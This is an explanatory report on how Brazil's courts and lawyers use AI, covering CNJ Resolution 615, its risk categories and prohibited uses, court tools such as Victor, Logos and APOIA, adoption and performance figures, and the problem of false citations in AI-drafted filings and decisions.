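# AI in Brazil's courts and legal profession: the rules on review, disclosure and false citations

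## Who runs Brazil's courts and who makes their AI rules

Brazil's courts use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort incoming cases, find precedents and draft decisions, and Brazilian lawyers use it to write court filings. Two bodies set professional rules for this work. The National Council of Justice (Conselho Nacional de Justiça, or CNJ) oversees the administration of the courts, and the Brazilian Bar Association (Ordem dos Advogados do Brasil, or OAB) licenses and disciplines lawyers. The main text for the courts is the Council's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), or Resolution 615. It governs judges and court staff, while lawyers are subject to procedural law and the Bar's rules.

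### The courts and their caseload

The judiciary has five branches: state, federal, labour, electoral and military. State courts hear all cases that the Constitution does not assign elsewhere, including most criminal, family, contract and consumer cases. Federal courts hear suits involving the federal government and its agencies, including most disputes over public pensions. The Superior Court of Justice sits above the state and federal courts and settles what federal statutes mean. Labour and electoral cases go up to their own superior courts. The Supreme Court is the highest court and makes the final decision on constitutional questions.

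CNJ's annual statistical report, *Justiça em Números 2025* (2025), counts 18,748 judges, 278,826 staff and 80.6 million cases pending in December 2024. The table shows the backlog in the four largest branches alongside the 2025 flow of cases from CNJ's *Monitoramento da Estratégia Nacional do Poder Judiciário* (2026). The flow figures come from a national performance target with a narrower count than the annual report, so the columns show proportions but do not reconcile with each other.

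| Branch | Pending, December 2024 | Received in 2025 | Decided in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 62.2 million | 20.15 million | 20.62 million |
| Federal | 11.9 million | 4.97 million | 5.43 million |
| Labour | 5.0 million | 3.43 million | 3.35 million |
| Electoral | 0.49 million | 0.45 million | 0.46 million |

The backlog has since shrunk. On 30 June 2026, Chief Justice Edson Fachin, who presides over both the Supreme Court and the Council, put it at 75 million cases, roughly one for every two voters. Brasil 247's *Fachin defende uso de IA no Judiciário* (2026) gives 75,011,830 at the start of the year, down from 84.4 million in 2023. Its 2024 figure of 79.1 million is lower than the one in the Council's annual report, but both sources show a decline.

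Even so, a Brazilian judge has 4,300 pending cases and a European judge has 145, according to a CNJ comparison. Some of that gap may come from differences in what counts as a case, since the Brazilian total includes proceedings to enforce judgments and collect tax debts. The pending tax collection cases are on average six years and nine months old. *Morosidade é desafio para o Judiciário* (Campos, 2026) reports that new cases grew by 61% over 16 years, while the number of judges grew by 18%.

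Much of this litigation is repetitive, and the state is party to a great deal of it. A CNJ management report (2025) lists pensions, tax, public servants, labour and health as the main areas of suits against public bodies. Ten thousand retirees may sue over the same clause in a benefit formula, raising the same legal question with different names, dates and amounts.

The Code of Civil Procedure of 2015 lets the courts answer such a question once. The Superior Court of Justice picks a few representative appeals, frames the shared question as a numbered theme and can suspend the other cases that raise it. Once it decides the theme, lower courts must apply the answer unless a judge can explain why a particular case is different. According to the law firm BMA, the court took up 99 new themes in 2025 and decided 78.

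Someone then has to check whether each case raises one of those themes or merely resembles it. Few legal tasks suit software better, because the work consists of matching a very large volume of text against a fixed list of labels. But a wrong match can freeze a case that should go ahead, or end it by applying the answer to a different legal question.

Justices of the Superior Court of Justice, acting alone, issued 560,938 decisions in 2025, according to BMA, or about 17,000 for each of the court's 33 seats. That is too many for a justice to draft personally, so legal advisers (*assessores*) and other clerks in a judge's office read the file, do the research and prepare a text for the judge to correct and sign. A judge reviewing an AI draft is therefore in a fairly familiar position, because judges already answer for text that others prepared. The person prompting the AI tool may well be a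 clerk, so Resolution 615 covers staff as well as judges.

### Four terms

A *language model* is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce likely continuations of the text a user gives it. For example, after "the court of appeal upheld the", a probable next word is "judgment". Large language models can also answer questions, summarise and write at length.

CNJ defines *generative AI*, the wider category, in Article 4 of Resolution 615 as AI specifically intended to generate or significantly modify text, images, audio, video or software code. A clerk who gives a chatbot a 300-page case file and asks for a two-page summary is using generative AI, and the written request is a *prompt*.

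*Case triage* means sorting incoming cases by subject, urgency or applicable precedent before a judge considers them. A triage program might label a new appeal "health insurance, refusal of treatment", flag a request for an urgent order and attach the number of a theme that seems to apply. Triage doesn't require generating text, so older classification software can do it.

A *false citation* is a reference to a precedent, statute or quotation that does not exist or does not say what the writer claims. Suppose a filing cites a Superior Court of Justice appeal, with its number, date and reporting justice, for the rule that airlines must compensate any delay over two hours. The citation is false if no appeal has that number. It is also false if the appeal exists but concerns a divorce, and this error is harder to catch because a quick search for the number brings up a real case. Language models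 are prone to both errors. Legal references follow a regular pattern, so a model can produce one that looks right but has no source.

### What the Council and the Bar can order

A 2004 constitutional amendment created the Council, which began work in June 2005. Its members come from the judiciary, the public prosecution service, the legal profession and civil society, most of them judges. It supervises the courts' administration, finances and discipline but does not decide lawsuits. It has no authority over the Supreme Court, so Resolution 615 does not bind the country's highest court.

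Under the Council's internal rules, its resolutions bind all other courts once it publishes them. *Resolução n. 615/2025 do Conselho Nacional de Justiça sobre Inteligência Artificial* (Ramos, 2026) reports that the judicial oversight offices (*corregedorias*), which inspect and discipline judges, pass on each new act at once, and that judges and staff comply almost by reflex. Judges who do not comply can be disciplined. On 11 February 2025 the Council voted to censure a judge who had sat through a prosecutor's misogynistic remarks about a victim and a defence lawyer during a jury trial. One of its grounds was that the judge had not followed the protocol on gender in judging, which the Council had made mandatory by a resolution in 2023. The penalty is on hold because the judge has retired on disability grounds.

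The Bar regulates lawyers, who must enrol in it to practise in Brazil. Under the federal statute on the legal profession, it can censure, fine, suspend or expel its members. It cannot give orders to judges, and the Council cannot discipline lawyers in private practice. Whether Resolution 615 applies to a lawyer's use of AI therefore depends on the tool. The resolution treats lawyers as "external users" when they use an AI service that a court provides, but it does not apply when they draft an appeal with a commercial chatbot, even though it binds the judge who will receive the appeal.

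The Bar helps monitor the courts' use of AI. If there are signs that a court's AI tool violates fundamental rights, the Bar may see the tool's impact assessments and petition for an audit. It also sends two representatives to the AI Committee, which helps the Council apply the resolution. They may speak but not vote.

### From Resolution 332 to Resolution 615

The Council issued its earlier rules on AI, Resolution 332, on 21 August 2020. *Uso da Inteligência Artificial no Judiciário Brasileiro*, by Leal and Trinks, compares them with the later rules. Under Resolution 332, courts had to check AI models for prejudice before using them, tell the Council about their projects and deposit the models on Sinapses, a national platform that began as a project of the state court of Rondônia. Any decision that a system proposed had to come with an explanation that a human authority could audit. The Council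 also discouraged predictive tools that would suggest decisions in criminal cases.

All this predates the public release of capable chatbots. In 2020, courts typically built or commissioned their AI tools, so they could register them. A court has far less control over a judge who uses a chatbot through a browser and a private subscription. CNJ acknowledges in the preamble to its new resolution that Resolution 332 focused on the case-management software of its day and needed updating for generative AI.

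On 30 November 2023 the Council set up a working group of judges, prosecutors, lawyers and researchers to propose rules for generative AI and revise the 2020 text. Leal and Trinks say its tasks included sorting uses into permitted, regulated and prohibited. Luiz Fernando Bandeira de Mello Filho, a member of the Council, coordinated the group. Its draft went to a public hearing in Brasília from 25 to 27 September 2024, where judges, outside experts, companies and civil society groups could comment. The full Council approved the resolution on 18 February 2025. It is dated 11 March, and the Council published it on 14 March.

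Resolution 615 took effect in mid-July 2025, 120 days after publication, and Resolution 332 lapsed at the same time. Courts had twelve months from publication, until mid-March 2026, to bring systems already in development or use into compliance.

The new text is much longer and more specific than the old one. It bans some uses and classifies the rest as high or low risk. A separate chapter covers language models, including those that judges and clerks subscribe to themselves.

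### Whether the Council had the authority

The Council wrote these rules when there was no statute on AI in the courts and Congress was still debating a general AI bill. This invites an objection, because under Brazilian public law a public body may do only what the law authorises. Spohr and Fontanela (2025) take a strict view of this rule in *Uso da inteligência artificial pelo Poder Judiciário e a legalidade da Resolução*, writing that an administrative act may not create rights, duties, prohibitions or penalties that no statute contains.

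They conclude that Resolution 615 is within the Council's powers. The Constitution lets the Council issue regulations within its own field, and in their view the resolution only formalises the courts' internal work and restates existing rights. Their approval depends on humans effectively supervising what the AI produces. They think that using AI in judging beyond the resolution's limits might require an act of Congress.

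The resolution appears to create new duties, despite the claim that it does not. Courts must now register AI systems, assess the effects of some of them and report failures within 72 hours, and they may not use software that recognises emotions from biometric data. Ramos offers a more convincing defence. He accepts that no statute authorises the resolution and classes it as an "autonomous" regulation, based directly on the Council's constitutional powers.

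The Supreme Court has let the Council make quite broad rules on that basis. In reviewing a 2008 resolution on wiretaps, it upheld provisions that listed what a judge's order must contain and placed duties on third parties, although no statute contained these requirements. It struck down a ban on requesting wiretap extensions during after-hours duty because the ban intruded on Congress's power to legislate on procedure. By this standard, rules on how courts buy, register and check software look fairly safe, but a rule that changed the parties' procedural rights would be much more likely to be struck down.

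The other worry is judicial independence. Brazilian judges are free to reach their own view of a case as long as they give reasons, and Ramos argues that the Council's resolutions turn this freedom into what he calls "livre convencimento orientado", or guided free conviction. His main example is the gender protocol, which began as a recommendation in 2022, became mandatory a year later and by 2025 could be part of the basis for a censure. He cites the jurist Lenio Streck, who doubts that an administrative body can prescribe interpretation at all. Ramos sees a further risk with AI, which is that a judge whom the Council encourages to use these tools may come to trust a fluent, well-reasoned draft without thinking it through.

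Ramos largely answers his own worry. He considers the influence a legitimate part of the Council's role and points to the safeguards in Resolution 615. Courts may not use systems that leave the user wholly dependent on the output, and they must train judges in the risks of automation. The parallel with the gender protocol is also imperfect, because that protocol tells judges how to approach the facts of a case, while Resolution 615 prescribes no reading of the law and no judge has to use generative AI.

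If steering happens, it is more likely to happen through the tools themselves. CNJ's list of low-risk uses, in the annex to the resolution, includes software that detects departures from a court's usual pattern of decisions, as internal support and to make case law more uniform. A judge warned that a draft ruling departs from the pattern is still free to sign it. But with 4,300 cases pending, the judge also has a reason to follow the pattern, which is quicker, and a ban on total dependence does little to change that.

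## What the courts use AI for

In November 2025 Brazil's courts described 157 AI projects to the National Council of Justice (CNJ), naming up to five tasks for each. The CNJ's *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) lists 69 projects that summarise documents, 59 that classify documents or cases, 56 that generate text such as orders and judgments, 37 that search by meaning instead of exact words, and 24 that group similar cases.

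Courts first used AI for sorting and have most recently begun using it for drafting. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Brazil* (2026), most of the AI initiatives that courts reported for 2024 were predictive or analytical, meaning they classify, match or forecast. In the November 2025 count, generative projects outnumbered predictive ones 82 to 57, although the two surveys covered different sets of courts.

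### Sorting appeals by theme

The Supreme Court's Victor was the first AI tool in the Brazilian judiciary. Depieri and Meier, in *Artificial Intelligence In Brazilian Courts*, trace it to a partnership with the University of Brasília that began in 2017. The court started using it in August 2018.

Victor works on extraordinary appeals, in which a party argues that a lower court's decision violates the Constitution. The Supreme Court takes such an appeal only if it raises a question of wider social, political, economic or legal importance, a requirement known as general repercussion. The court calls these questions themes and numbers them, much as the Superior Court of Justice does. In 2019 it sent about 36,000 appeals back to the lower courts, roughly half of them for reasons related to general repercussion. Finding those appeals by hand meant opening the files one at a time.

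Victor handles a file in four steps, which take about five seconds in total:

1. Optical character recognition turns scanned pages into text that software can process.
2. The program splits the case file into separate documents.
3. It labels each document by its role, such as the appeal itself or the decision under appeal.
4. It compares the case with the most common themes and suggests a match.

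A classifier does the labelling and matching. It learns from examples that people have already labelled, adjusting the weight of words and phrases until its labels agree with theirs as often as possible. It then scores each new appeal for every theme. An appeal by a municipal teacher who wants a higher base salary might score 0.91 for a theme on teachers' pay and 0.04 for one on public pensions. If the court has set the cut-off at 0.8, the program suggests the teachers' pay theme. A lower cut-off would find more of the appeals that belong to a theme, but it would also suggest the theme for more appeals that only resemble them.

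In its 2018 management report, the Supreme Court states that Victor labels documents with 94.13% accuracy, which means about six wrong labels in every hundred documents. The figure does not show how often Victor picks the right theme, though a wrong label can spoil the match if the program then looks for the constitutional question in the wrong text. The court also reports that Victor sorts five documents in four seconds, while an employee would need 44 minutes, but this comparison leaves out the time an employee spends checking Victor's work.

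The court trained Victor on about 22,000 appeals from 2014 to 2017, so they include no examples of a theme created in 2024. Depieri and Meier found no public information on how the court has updated the tool since or how many cases it has affected, and lawyers cannot tell whether Victor assessed their appeal.

Elis, at the state court of Pernambuco, screens new tax collection suits for problems that would stop them from going ahead, such as errors in the debt certificate, a debt that is too old to collect or a suit filed in the wrong court. This is easier than matching constitutional themes, because tax collection suits follow a standard form and much of the check is comparing names, dates and amounts.

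### Finding similar cases and precedents

To search by meaning, a program turns each document into a long list of numbers that works like a position on a map. Texts about the same subject are close together even when they use different words, so a petition about "dismissal without cause" is near one about "termination on the employer's initiative". When a clerk enters a new appeal, the program returns the nearest documents. To group cases, it looks for sets of many documents that are close together.

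Grouping doesn't need a list of themes, so it can reveal a wave of similar suits before any theme exists for them. The Supreme Court launched VitorIA for this purpose in May 2023. According to the court's annual reports, the tool helped identify four new themes in 2023 and 19 in 2024, on matters such as teachers' pay, taxes and health insurance. This is better evidence than a test accuracy score, because the court later recognised each theme. But it doesn't show how many of the themes staff would have found without the tool, or how many groups didn't lead to a theme.

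The Superior Court of Justice has two similar tools. Athos, which dates from 2019, checks appeals before the court assigns them to a justice. It looks for groups that raise the same question and flags points on which judges have taken different positions. Sócrates compares new appeals with 300,000 resolved cases and looks for judgments that could serve as precedents. The court's target is for Sócrates to cut the time to an appellate judgment by 25%.

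Only 29 of the 157 projects draw on Codex, the Council's national repository of more than 386 million lawsuits. In the Council's parallel survey of courts, *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025), 90% of respondents said their AI systems use the court's own data. A judge in Ceará who uses such a system to search for similar cases may therefore never see how the courts in Paraná decided the same question.

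If a search program returns five similar cases, the judge can read all five but will not learn of a sixth that the program ranked too low to include. Barboza and Buss (2026) argue in *Quem decide o que o juiz vê?* ("Who decides what the judge sees?") that Resolution 615 still leaves decisive stages of judging uncontrolled. Search may well be one of them, because it happens before there is a draft for the judge to review.

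### Drafting reports and decisions

A drafting tool adds a language model to the search. Suppose a warehouse worker sues for unpaid overtime and the case file runs to 600 pages. A clerk uses the court's electronic system to request a report, the part of a Brazilian judgment that sets out the parties' claims and the main events of the case. The tool extracts the file's text and passes the relevant parts to the model with an instruction. For a draft ruling, it can also search for earlier decisions on overtime and pass those along. The model writes from this material, and the clerk or judge edits the result.

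The courts have built several tools that do some or all of this.

| Tool | Court | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Maria | Supreme Court | Summaries of the justices' votes, summaries of the facts, answers to set questions about new cases |
| Logos | Superior Court of Justice | Case reports, draft decisions, analysis of whether an appeal is admissible |
| Assis | State court of Rio de Janeiro | Reports and draft decisions in the judge's own style, answers about the case file |
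| APOIA | Any court, through a national platform | Reports, case summaries, revised text, lists of repetitive suits |
| ChatJT | Labour courts | Case-law searches, summaries, headnotes |
| Galileu | Regional labour court of Rio Grande do Sul | Draft judgments |

Ferrari, a federal judge, explains in *Brazilian Choices in Regulating Generative AI* that ChatJT's database contains all labour court decisions, from trial courts up to the Superior Labour Court, and that the tool also has access to the documents in each case. Ferrari expects this to reduce the invented references that general-purpose chatbots produce. That is reasonable, because a model that has retrieved a real decision is less likely to make one up. But it can still misstate the decision, which produces a false citation to a real case.

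Assis uses models based on OpenAI's GPT-4 and adapts its drafts to each judge, drawing on that judge's earlier decisions and reports. This reduces editing, but it may also make errors easier to miss, because a judge has less reason to read carefully when the phrasing and structure are familiar.

The Supreme Court developed Maria with six private companies, including Palantir and the legal database JusBrasil, and launched it in December 2024. Its first functions were mostly for writing summaries, but the court's president at the time said it would soon find related case law too. The Superior Court of Justice developed Logos itself and launched it in February 2025. Bonin (2026) reports in *STJ vai treinar ministros do tribunal sobre uso de inteligência artificial* that the court will train its justices to produce case reports and draft decisions with Logos.

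APOIA began at the federal regional court based in Rio de Janeiro. The Council made it available to all courts in May 2025, partly as a safer alternative to private tools. It works with several models, including ChatGPT and Gemini, and has a shared bank of prompts, so clerks can reuse prompts that worked in other states.

A court-provided tool often depends on a model that the court did not build. Among the 51 courts in the Council's survey, 24 use Google's Gemini, 21 use OpenAI's GPT models, 10 use Meta's Llama and nine use Anthropic's Claude. Twelve use a model of their own or one not on the list. The court controls the prompts, the database and the link to its case files, but the company decides when to replace the model, so tests of one version may be a poor guide to how the next one performs.

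An office may build its whole routine around AI. Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a judge in São Paulo, moved from a domestic violence court to a civil court in 2025. He told Galf (2026), in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, that he would not have moved without AI, given the volume and repetition of the work. He planned the new workflow with his staff and says he has always insisted on checking everything. Queiroz (2026) reports in *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA* that the judges' school in Rio de Janeiro, in its November 2026 manual, accepts AI at almost every stage of preparing a decision, from the first analysis of the case to the writing and revision of the judgment.

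### How many courts and judges use AI

Published adoption figures range from 27% to 94%, mostly because they count different things. The highest comes from Cetic.br's *Órgãos públicos federais e estaduais, por uso de tecnologias de inteligência artificial*, a table from a survey of whether public bodies had used AI in the previous 12 months. A court with one small pilot could therefore count the same as a court where every judge drafts with AI. The CNJ's surveys count projects, and its *Pesquisa Inteligência Artificial no Judiciário 2024* (2025) has the widest coverage, with answers from 92 of the 95 courts and judicial councils.

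| What the figure counts | Result | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial bodies that used any AI in the past 12 months | 94% | 2025 | Cetic.br |
| State, federal and labour courts with AI in regular use | 33 of the 51 that answered | November 2025 | CNJ |
| AI projects in those three branches | 157, with 92 in regular use | November 2025 | CNJ |
| AI projects in all courts and judicial councils | 178 | 2024 | CNJ |
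| Judges who had used generative AI for work | 27% | 2024 | Depieri and Meier |
| Court staff who had used generative AI for work | 31.4% | 2024 | Depieri and Meier |

Camargo (2026), in *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos*, reported the 94% in July 2026 but also said that 99% of judicial bodies use AI. That 99% is actually the share of judicial bodies with a committee for information technology or data governance, according to the slides for Cetic.br's *TIC Governo 2025* (2026).

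The later survey counted 157 projects, down from 178, but it left out the superior courts, the electoral courts and the judicial councils, so the fall doesn't mean that courts gave up on AI. Six courts in the three branches it covered didn't answer. If none of those six had AI in regular use, the share of courts using it regularly would be 58% instead of 65%.

Another common figure is "almost 46%" of courts, which Castro (2026) repeated in August 2026 in *Inteligência Artificial está transformando o trabalho dos juízes brasileiros*. It appears to be the share of courts that reported using generative AI in 2024, so it was about two years old by then and did not count classifiers such as Victor.

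The figures for individual judges and staff are old too. Justen (2026) cites the Council's 2024 research, which found that about half of judges and staff had some experience with generative AI. That would include people who had tried it only once, outside work. Among judges who did use it for work, 71% looked up information on a subject, 65% created text and 47% summarised it. *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026), published on 2 December 2026, reports a newer Council survey in which use had risen sharply.

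The project count also includes a good deal of duplication. Each court can develop its own tools, and according to the minutes of a December 2025 AI Committee meeting, tools are used mostly within the court that built them, with little sharing through Sinapses (CNJ, 2025). Dozens of courts are therefore solving much the same problems, each running its own tests and making its own mistakes.

Courts also abandon some projects. Depieri and Meier cite research in which more than 65% of recorded projects had ended by the close of 2023. The Council's 2024 survey listed only 12 of 92 older projects (13%) as discontinued, but the Council had counted 140 projects in 2023, which leaves about 48 with no reported outcome. The true rate of abandonment probably lies between the two percentages.

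### Evidence on accuracy and speed

Courts adopt AI mainly to work faster. Of the 157 projects the CNJ counted, 105 aim to speed up cases and 51 aim to improve the quality of decisions. Only 32 track performance indicators regularly, and 48 have no formal indicators. Thirteen publish performance reports, and 53 produce them for internal use only. The CNJ's survey of courts rates their concern about factual errors and invented content as "very high".

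The figures that courts publish about drafting tools mostly measure activity. The labour court in Rio Grande do Sul announced that Galileu had produced 1,954 draft judgments in April 2025, or 108.5 per working day. The average Brazilian judge issues nine decisions a day, so this is about the daily output of twelve judges. How much the tool contributed depends on whether judges signed most of the drafts with light editing or rewrote them, and the announcement does not include that information.

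ChatJT had more than 26,000 users and over a million conversations by November 2025, eight months after its launch. Ferrari calls its adoption remarkably strong, and the number of users is impressive for an optional tool. But users averaged only about 38 conversations each, or fewer than five a month. They had also created nearly 17,000 custom assistants for particular tasks but had shared only 429 of them with colleagues. The figures suggest that a core group uses the tool heavily and many others use it occasionally, though averages alone cannot confirm this.

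Neither set of numbers has a comparison group. A court could create one by giving a tool to a randomly chosen half of its offices six months before the rest. It could then compare the two groups on the time from filing to judgment and how often higher courts overturned their decisions. It would also need to check a sample of citations by hand, since a party may not notice an invented precedent or may not be able to afford an appeal.

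A case in Maranhão shows what can go wrong when output is the only measure. A judge there issued about 80 decisions a month in the first seven months of 2024, then 969 in August, or one every eleven minutes over 22 eight-hour working days. Inspectors found non-existent precedents and generic rulings that did not deal with each case's details.

### Whether AI brings more lawsuits

In 2025 the news site Rest of World reported that AI was helping Brazilian judges close cases faster and lawyers file new ones faster. If both effects are real and of similar size, the courts could decide many more cases and still have the same backlog.

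The claim about lawyers is plausible. Because so much Brazilian litigation is repetitive, a firm with one good petition can use a language model to adapt it for the next client in minutes. A suit over a small bank fee may then be worth filing, even if it would not have justified an afternoon of a lawyer's time. Lawyers' use of AI also seems to be high, although the evidence is second-hand. AcademicJobs' *A Revolução da IA Generativa no Setor Jurídico Brasileiro* describes a survey by the law school FGV Direito SP in which about 80% of more than 1,800 legal professionals used generative AI frequently. But the sample mixes lawyers with judges, prosecutors and managers. Lawyers who draft faster may also spend less time on the same number of cases.

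Litigation was also growing long before chatbots. The 61% rise in new cases over 16 years works out at about 3% a year, and lawyers had capable chatbots for only the last few of those years. Some increase since 2023 was likely anyway, so a rise in filings since then is weak evidence by itself. The claim could still be true, because a 16-year average doesn't show whether growth sped up recently.

The courts' backlog has shrunk since 2023, and some of the reduction credited to judges' use of AI probably came from a rule on tax collection suits. The timing is consistent with AI having helped, since 128 of the 157 AI projects began in 2024 or 2025. But in February 2024 the Council also told judges to close tax collection suits worth less than 10,000 reais that had made no progress for over a year and in which the court had not reached the debtor or found assets to seize. Tax collection makes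 up a large part of the backlog, and judges don't need AI to close a stalled suit under this rule.

The labour courts have the AI tools ChatJT and Galileu, but in 2025 they were the only one of the four largest branches to decide fewer cases than they received. National totals cannot show whether the gap would have been wider without the tools or whether they made no difference. Better evidence would come from tracking how many suits law firms file before and after they adopt drafting software, and comparing the change with that at similar firms that have not adopted it.

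The courts already use an AI tool, APOIA, that can flag repetitive lawsuits and "predatory" litigation, the Brazilian term for abusive suits that lawyers file in bulk. Brasil 247 reports that Chief Justice Fachin expects the technology to help identify procedural abuse without replacing judges. Text similarity is a poor guide to abuse because people with the same valid claim will file nearly identical petitions, and so will a lawyer who invents clients. To tell them apart, someone has to check whether the clients exist and agreed to sue.

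## Deciding whether a court may use an AI tool

Before a court uses an AI tool, it must classify the tool as prohibited, high-risk or low-risk. Articles 9 to 11 of Resolution 615 set out the procedure, and an annex lists the purposes that count as high or low risk. The category depends mainly on what the tool is for, so a simple formula that scores defendants can be prohibited, while a large language model that removes names from judgments is low-risk. Courts may use high-risk tools, but they must assess their impact on fundamental rights and audit them regularly.

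### What courts may not use

Article 10 prohibits four kinds of system because of the excessive risk they pose to information security, fundamental rights or the independence of judges:

1. Systems whose results nobody can review or change, or that leave the user wholly dependent on the result.
2. Systems that evaluate people's personality, characteristics or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending as part of the reasoning for a decision, or that build personal profiles to support decisions in labour cases.
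3. Systems that rank people by behaviour, social situation or personality to assess how plausible their claims or testimony are.
4. Systems that recognise emotions from biometric data, such as a witness's face or voice.

The Portuguese original published by the National Council of Justice (CNJ) bans profiling in labour cases, but the CNJ's English translation, *Resolution No. 615/2025* (2025), omits the ban. The ban would stop a labour court from rejecting an overtime claim because a model predicts that workers with a similar profile tend to exaggerate their hours.

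A permitted tool can become prohibited when its supplier adds a function. Courts therefore have to keep monitoring their tools, stop using any that become prohibited, and record the reasons on Sinapses.

### The high-risk and low-risk lists

The English translation labels the high-risk purposes HR1 to HR5 and the low-risk purposes LR1 to LR8. The Portuguese text in CNJ's *Anexo da Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) uses AR and BR instead.

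| Code | High-risk purpose | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| HR1 | Identifying profiles or behaviour patterns of people or groups | Situations of "minimal or controlled" risk under objective criteria |
| HR2 | Judging whether evidence is adequate and how much weight it deserves, in contested cases | None |
| HR3 | Investigating facts and interpreting them as crimes or lesser offences | Routine work in carrying out criminal sentences and measures for young offenders |
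| HR4 | Reaching conclusive judgments on how a law or precedent applies to particular facts, including the type and amount of damages | None |
| HR5 | Recognising faces or other biometric data to monitor behaviour | Confirming one person's identity, or justified public security work |

Most of the low-risk purposes come with a condition.

| Code | Low-risk purpose | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| LR1 | Routine procedural and administrative work, such as sorting and grouping cases, completing records and summarising documents | A responsible person supervises |
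| LR2 | Detecting patterns in decisions, departures from those patterns, and relevant precedents | The tool supports internal work and does not replace human evaluation of cases |
| LR3 | Giving judges management reports and statistical analyses of past decisions | The tool does not replace human evaluation or make moral judgments about evidence or people |
| LR4 | Producing supporting texts for judicial documents | The judge supervises and settles the final version, based on the judge's instructions |
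| LR5 | Improving or formatting work a person has already done, or preparing for a high-risk task | Improvements do not materially change the result |
| LR6 | Statistical analysis for judicial policy | People supervise continuously |
| LR7 | Transcribing audio and video for a judge | A responsible person does the final review |
| LR8 | Anonymising documents | None |

Both lists cover tools that "perform or support" a listed activity, so a tool can be high-risk even if it only assists a judge.

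The lists have gaps, however. The resolution doesn't define the "minimal or controlled" risk that would exempt a tool from HR1. The annex doesn't classify a tool that fits neither list, or one that has a low-risk purpose but fails the condition. For example, a chatbot that advises tenants on whether they have a claim is hard to classify because it neither manages cases nor supports a judge. The court would have to rely on the general factors in Article 9.

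### Who classifies a tool, and when

The court that develops or buys a tool classifies it. The factors in Article 9 are the tool's potential effect on fundamental rights, the complexity of the model, the amount of sensitive data, financial sustainability, and both intended and potential uses. Financial sustainability is an odd factor, since a tool's expense doesn't make it more dangerous to the parties. Potential uses matter much more. If a court buys a writing assistant to correct grammar but clerks can also ask it who should win a case, the court has to take that second use into account.

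The court should preferably classify a tool by risk during testing, though it can wait until internal use begins if the tool is low-risk. This is slightly circular, because the court needs some idea of the risk before it knows how long it may wait. The timing also fits badly with Article 24, which requires courts to register high-risk tools before development starts, because a court that first considers the risk during testing may already have missed that deadline.

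Courts applying the same lists will not always agree, so the AI Committee must set common criteria after hearing the courts, developers and civil society. This is a duty in the Portuguese text (*fixará*), although the translation says "may establish". A CNJ ordinance of April 2026 (CNJ, 2026) again lists it among the Committee's tasks. In September 2025, the Committee had assigned a working group to the annex and the classification procedure. According to the minutes, CNJ's *Ata n. 2349177* (2025), the aim was to give each court a protocol for its own analysis, not to validate the courts' systems.

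The regional labour court of Rio Grande do Sul (TRT4) runs the drafting tool Galileu. On 14 May 2026, two months after the deadline for bringing existing systems into compliance, the court was still discussing the classification of its tools and the method for assessing their risks, according to the agenda in its *Ata de reunião Subcomitê de Governança de Inteligência Artificial* (2026).

Courts that classify the risk of their own AI tools have a conflict of interest, because a low-risk label means less work and the people who choose it may have built the tool. At the state court of Amazonas, for example, the AI governance committee is itself developing Arandu Gabinete, a tool for the offices of appellate judges, according to Gusmão (2026) in *Inteligência artificial vai acelerar processos no Tribunal de Justiça do AM*.

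The AI Committee can change a court's classification of a tool, either on its own initiative or in response to a reasoned request, and must publish a technical report explaining why. It can also order an impact assessment when that would be proportionate. Article 9 doesn't limit who may request a reclassification, so a lawyer who suspects that a court has misclassified a tool could presumably do so. The full Council can confirm, change or take over the Committee's decisions.

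Courts need the Committee's permission in advance for facial recognition or biometric analysis under HR5. For other uses on the high-risk list, they can classify the tool and go ahead once they have met the other requirements.

The Committee must also review the high-risk list at least once a year. In November 2025 its members agreed to let the resolution mature and then make any changes together, according to CNJ's *Ata n. 2395889* (2025). CNJ's *Resolução nº 674, de 25 de março de 2026* (2026) later amended the resolution, but only to add a third Council member to the Committee, and it left both lists unchanged.

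### Classifying four common tools

Grouping appeals by precedent is usually low-risk, because LR1 covers grouping cases and LR2 covers finding relevant precedents. Athos, at the Superior Court of Justice, does this kind of work. The low-risk classification becomes doubtful if a match has automatic consequences. Suppose a tool links a health insurance appeal to a theme on refusal of treatment, and the court's system suspends the appeal before anyone opens the file. The tool has then applied a precedent to the facts of a case, which looks like HR4, and nobody has supervised it as LR1 requires. If staff could not undo the match, the tool would be prohibited.

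A tool classed as low-risk still has to work well. Tamer (2025), in *Regulação da inteligência artificial no Judiciário brasileiro*, reads the resolution as allowing AI only where it benefits the people who use the courts. He concludes that a court should improve or abandon a tool that groups cases wrongly, and he recommends letting the parties see how and why the tool grouped their case with others. That would be a useful check, since a person whose appeal was stopped by a bad match has a strong reason to spot it.

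**Summarising witness statements.** LR1 expressly includes summaries, and LR7 covers transcribing the hearing. But a summary can change the weight of evidence without appearing to evaluate it. If a witness to a bus accident says, "I think the light was red, but I was looking at my phone", a summary that reads "the witness stated that the light was red" makes the evidence sound stronger. The tool would probably still be low-risk, because the Council put summaries in LR1 even though every summary leaves something out.

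The label would change to HR2 if the court also asked the tool to assess which of two witnesses is more reliable. The tool would be prohibited if it based that assessment on a witness's personality or social situation, and so would software that looked for nervousness in a witness's face. A supplier could sell all of these as features of one hearing assistant, so the court needs to classify each function, not just the product.

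**Calculating moral damages.** In Brazilian law, moral damages compensate for harm such as distress or humiliation. A tool that proposes an amount for a particular person, such as 5,500 reais for a passenger whose flight was delayed, is high-risk because HR4 expressly includes putting a figure on damages. A tool that only reports past awards, for example that they ranged from 3,000 to 8,000 reais for similar delays, gives the judge statistical support under LR3.

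The difference is clear in principle but may be slight in practice. A busy judge can take the middle of the range, especially if the report highlights the average. The choice of "similar" cases also affects the result, because including delays that made passengers miss a funeral would raise the average. A court that wants to rely on LR3 should at least let the judge see and change the comparison group.

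Courts may not use a score of a person's likelihood of reoffending in the reasoning for a decision, such as whether to hold a defendant before trial. The ban applies even if the judge can disregard the score. It also applies to a score based only on past convictions, because it covers any assessment of a person's characteristics or behaviour for this purpose.

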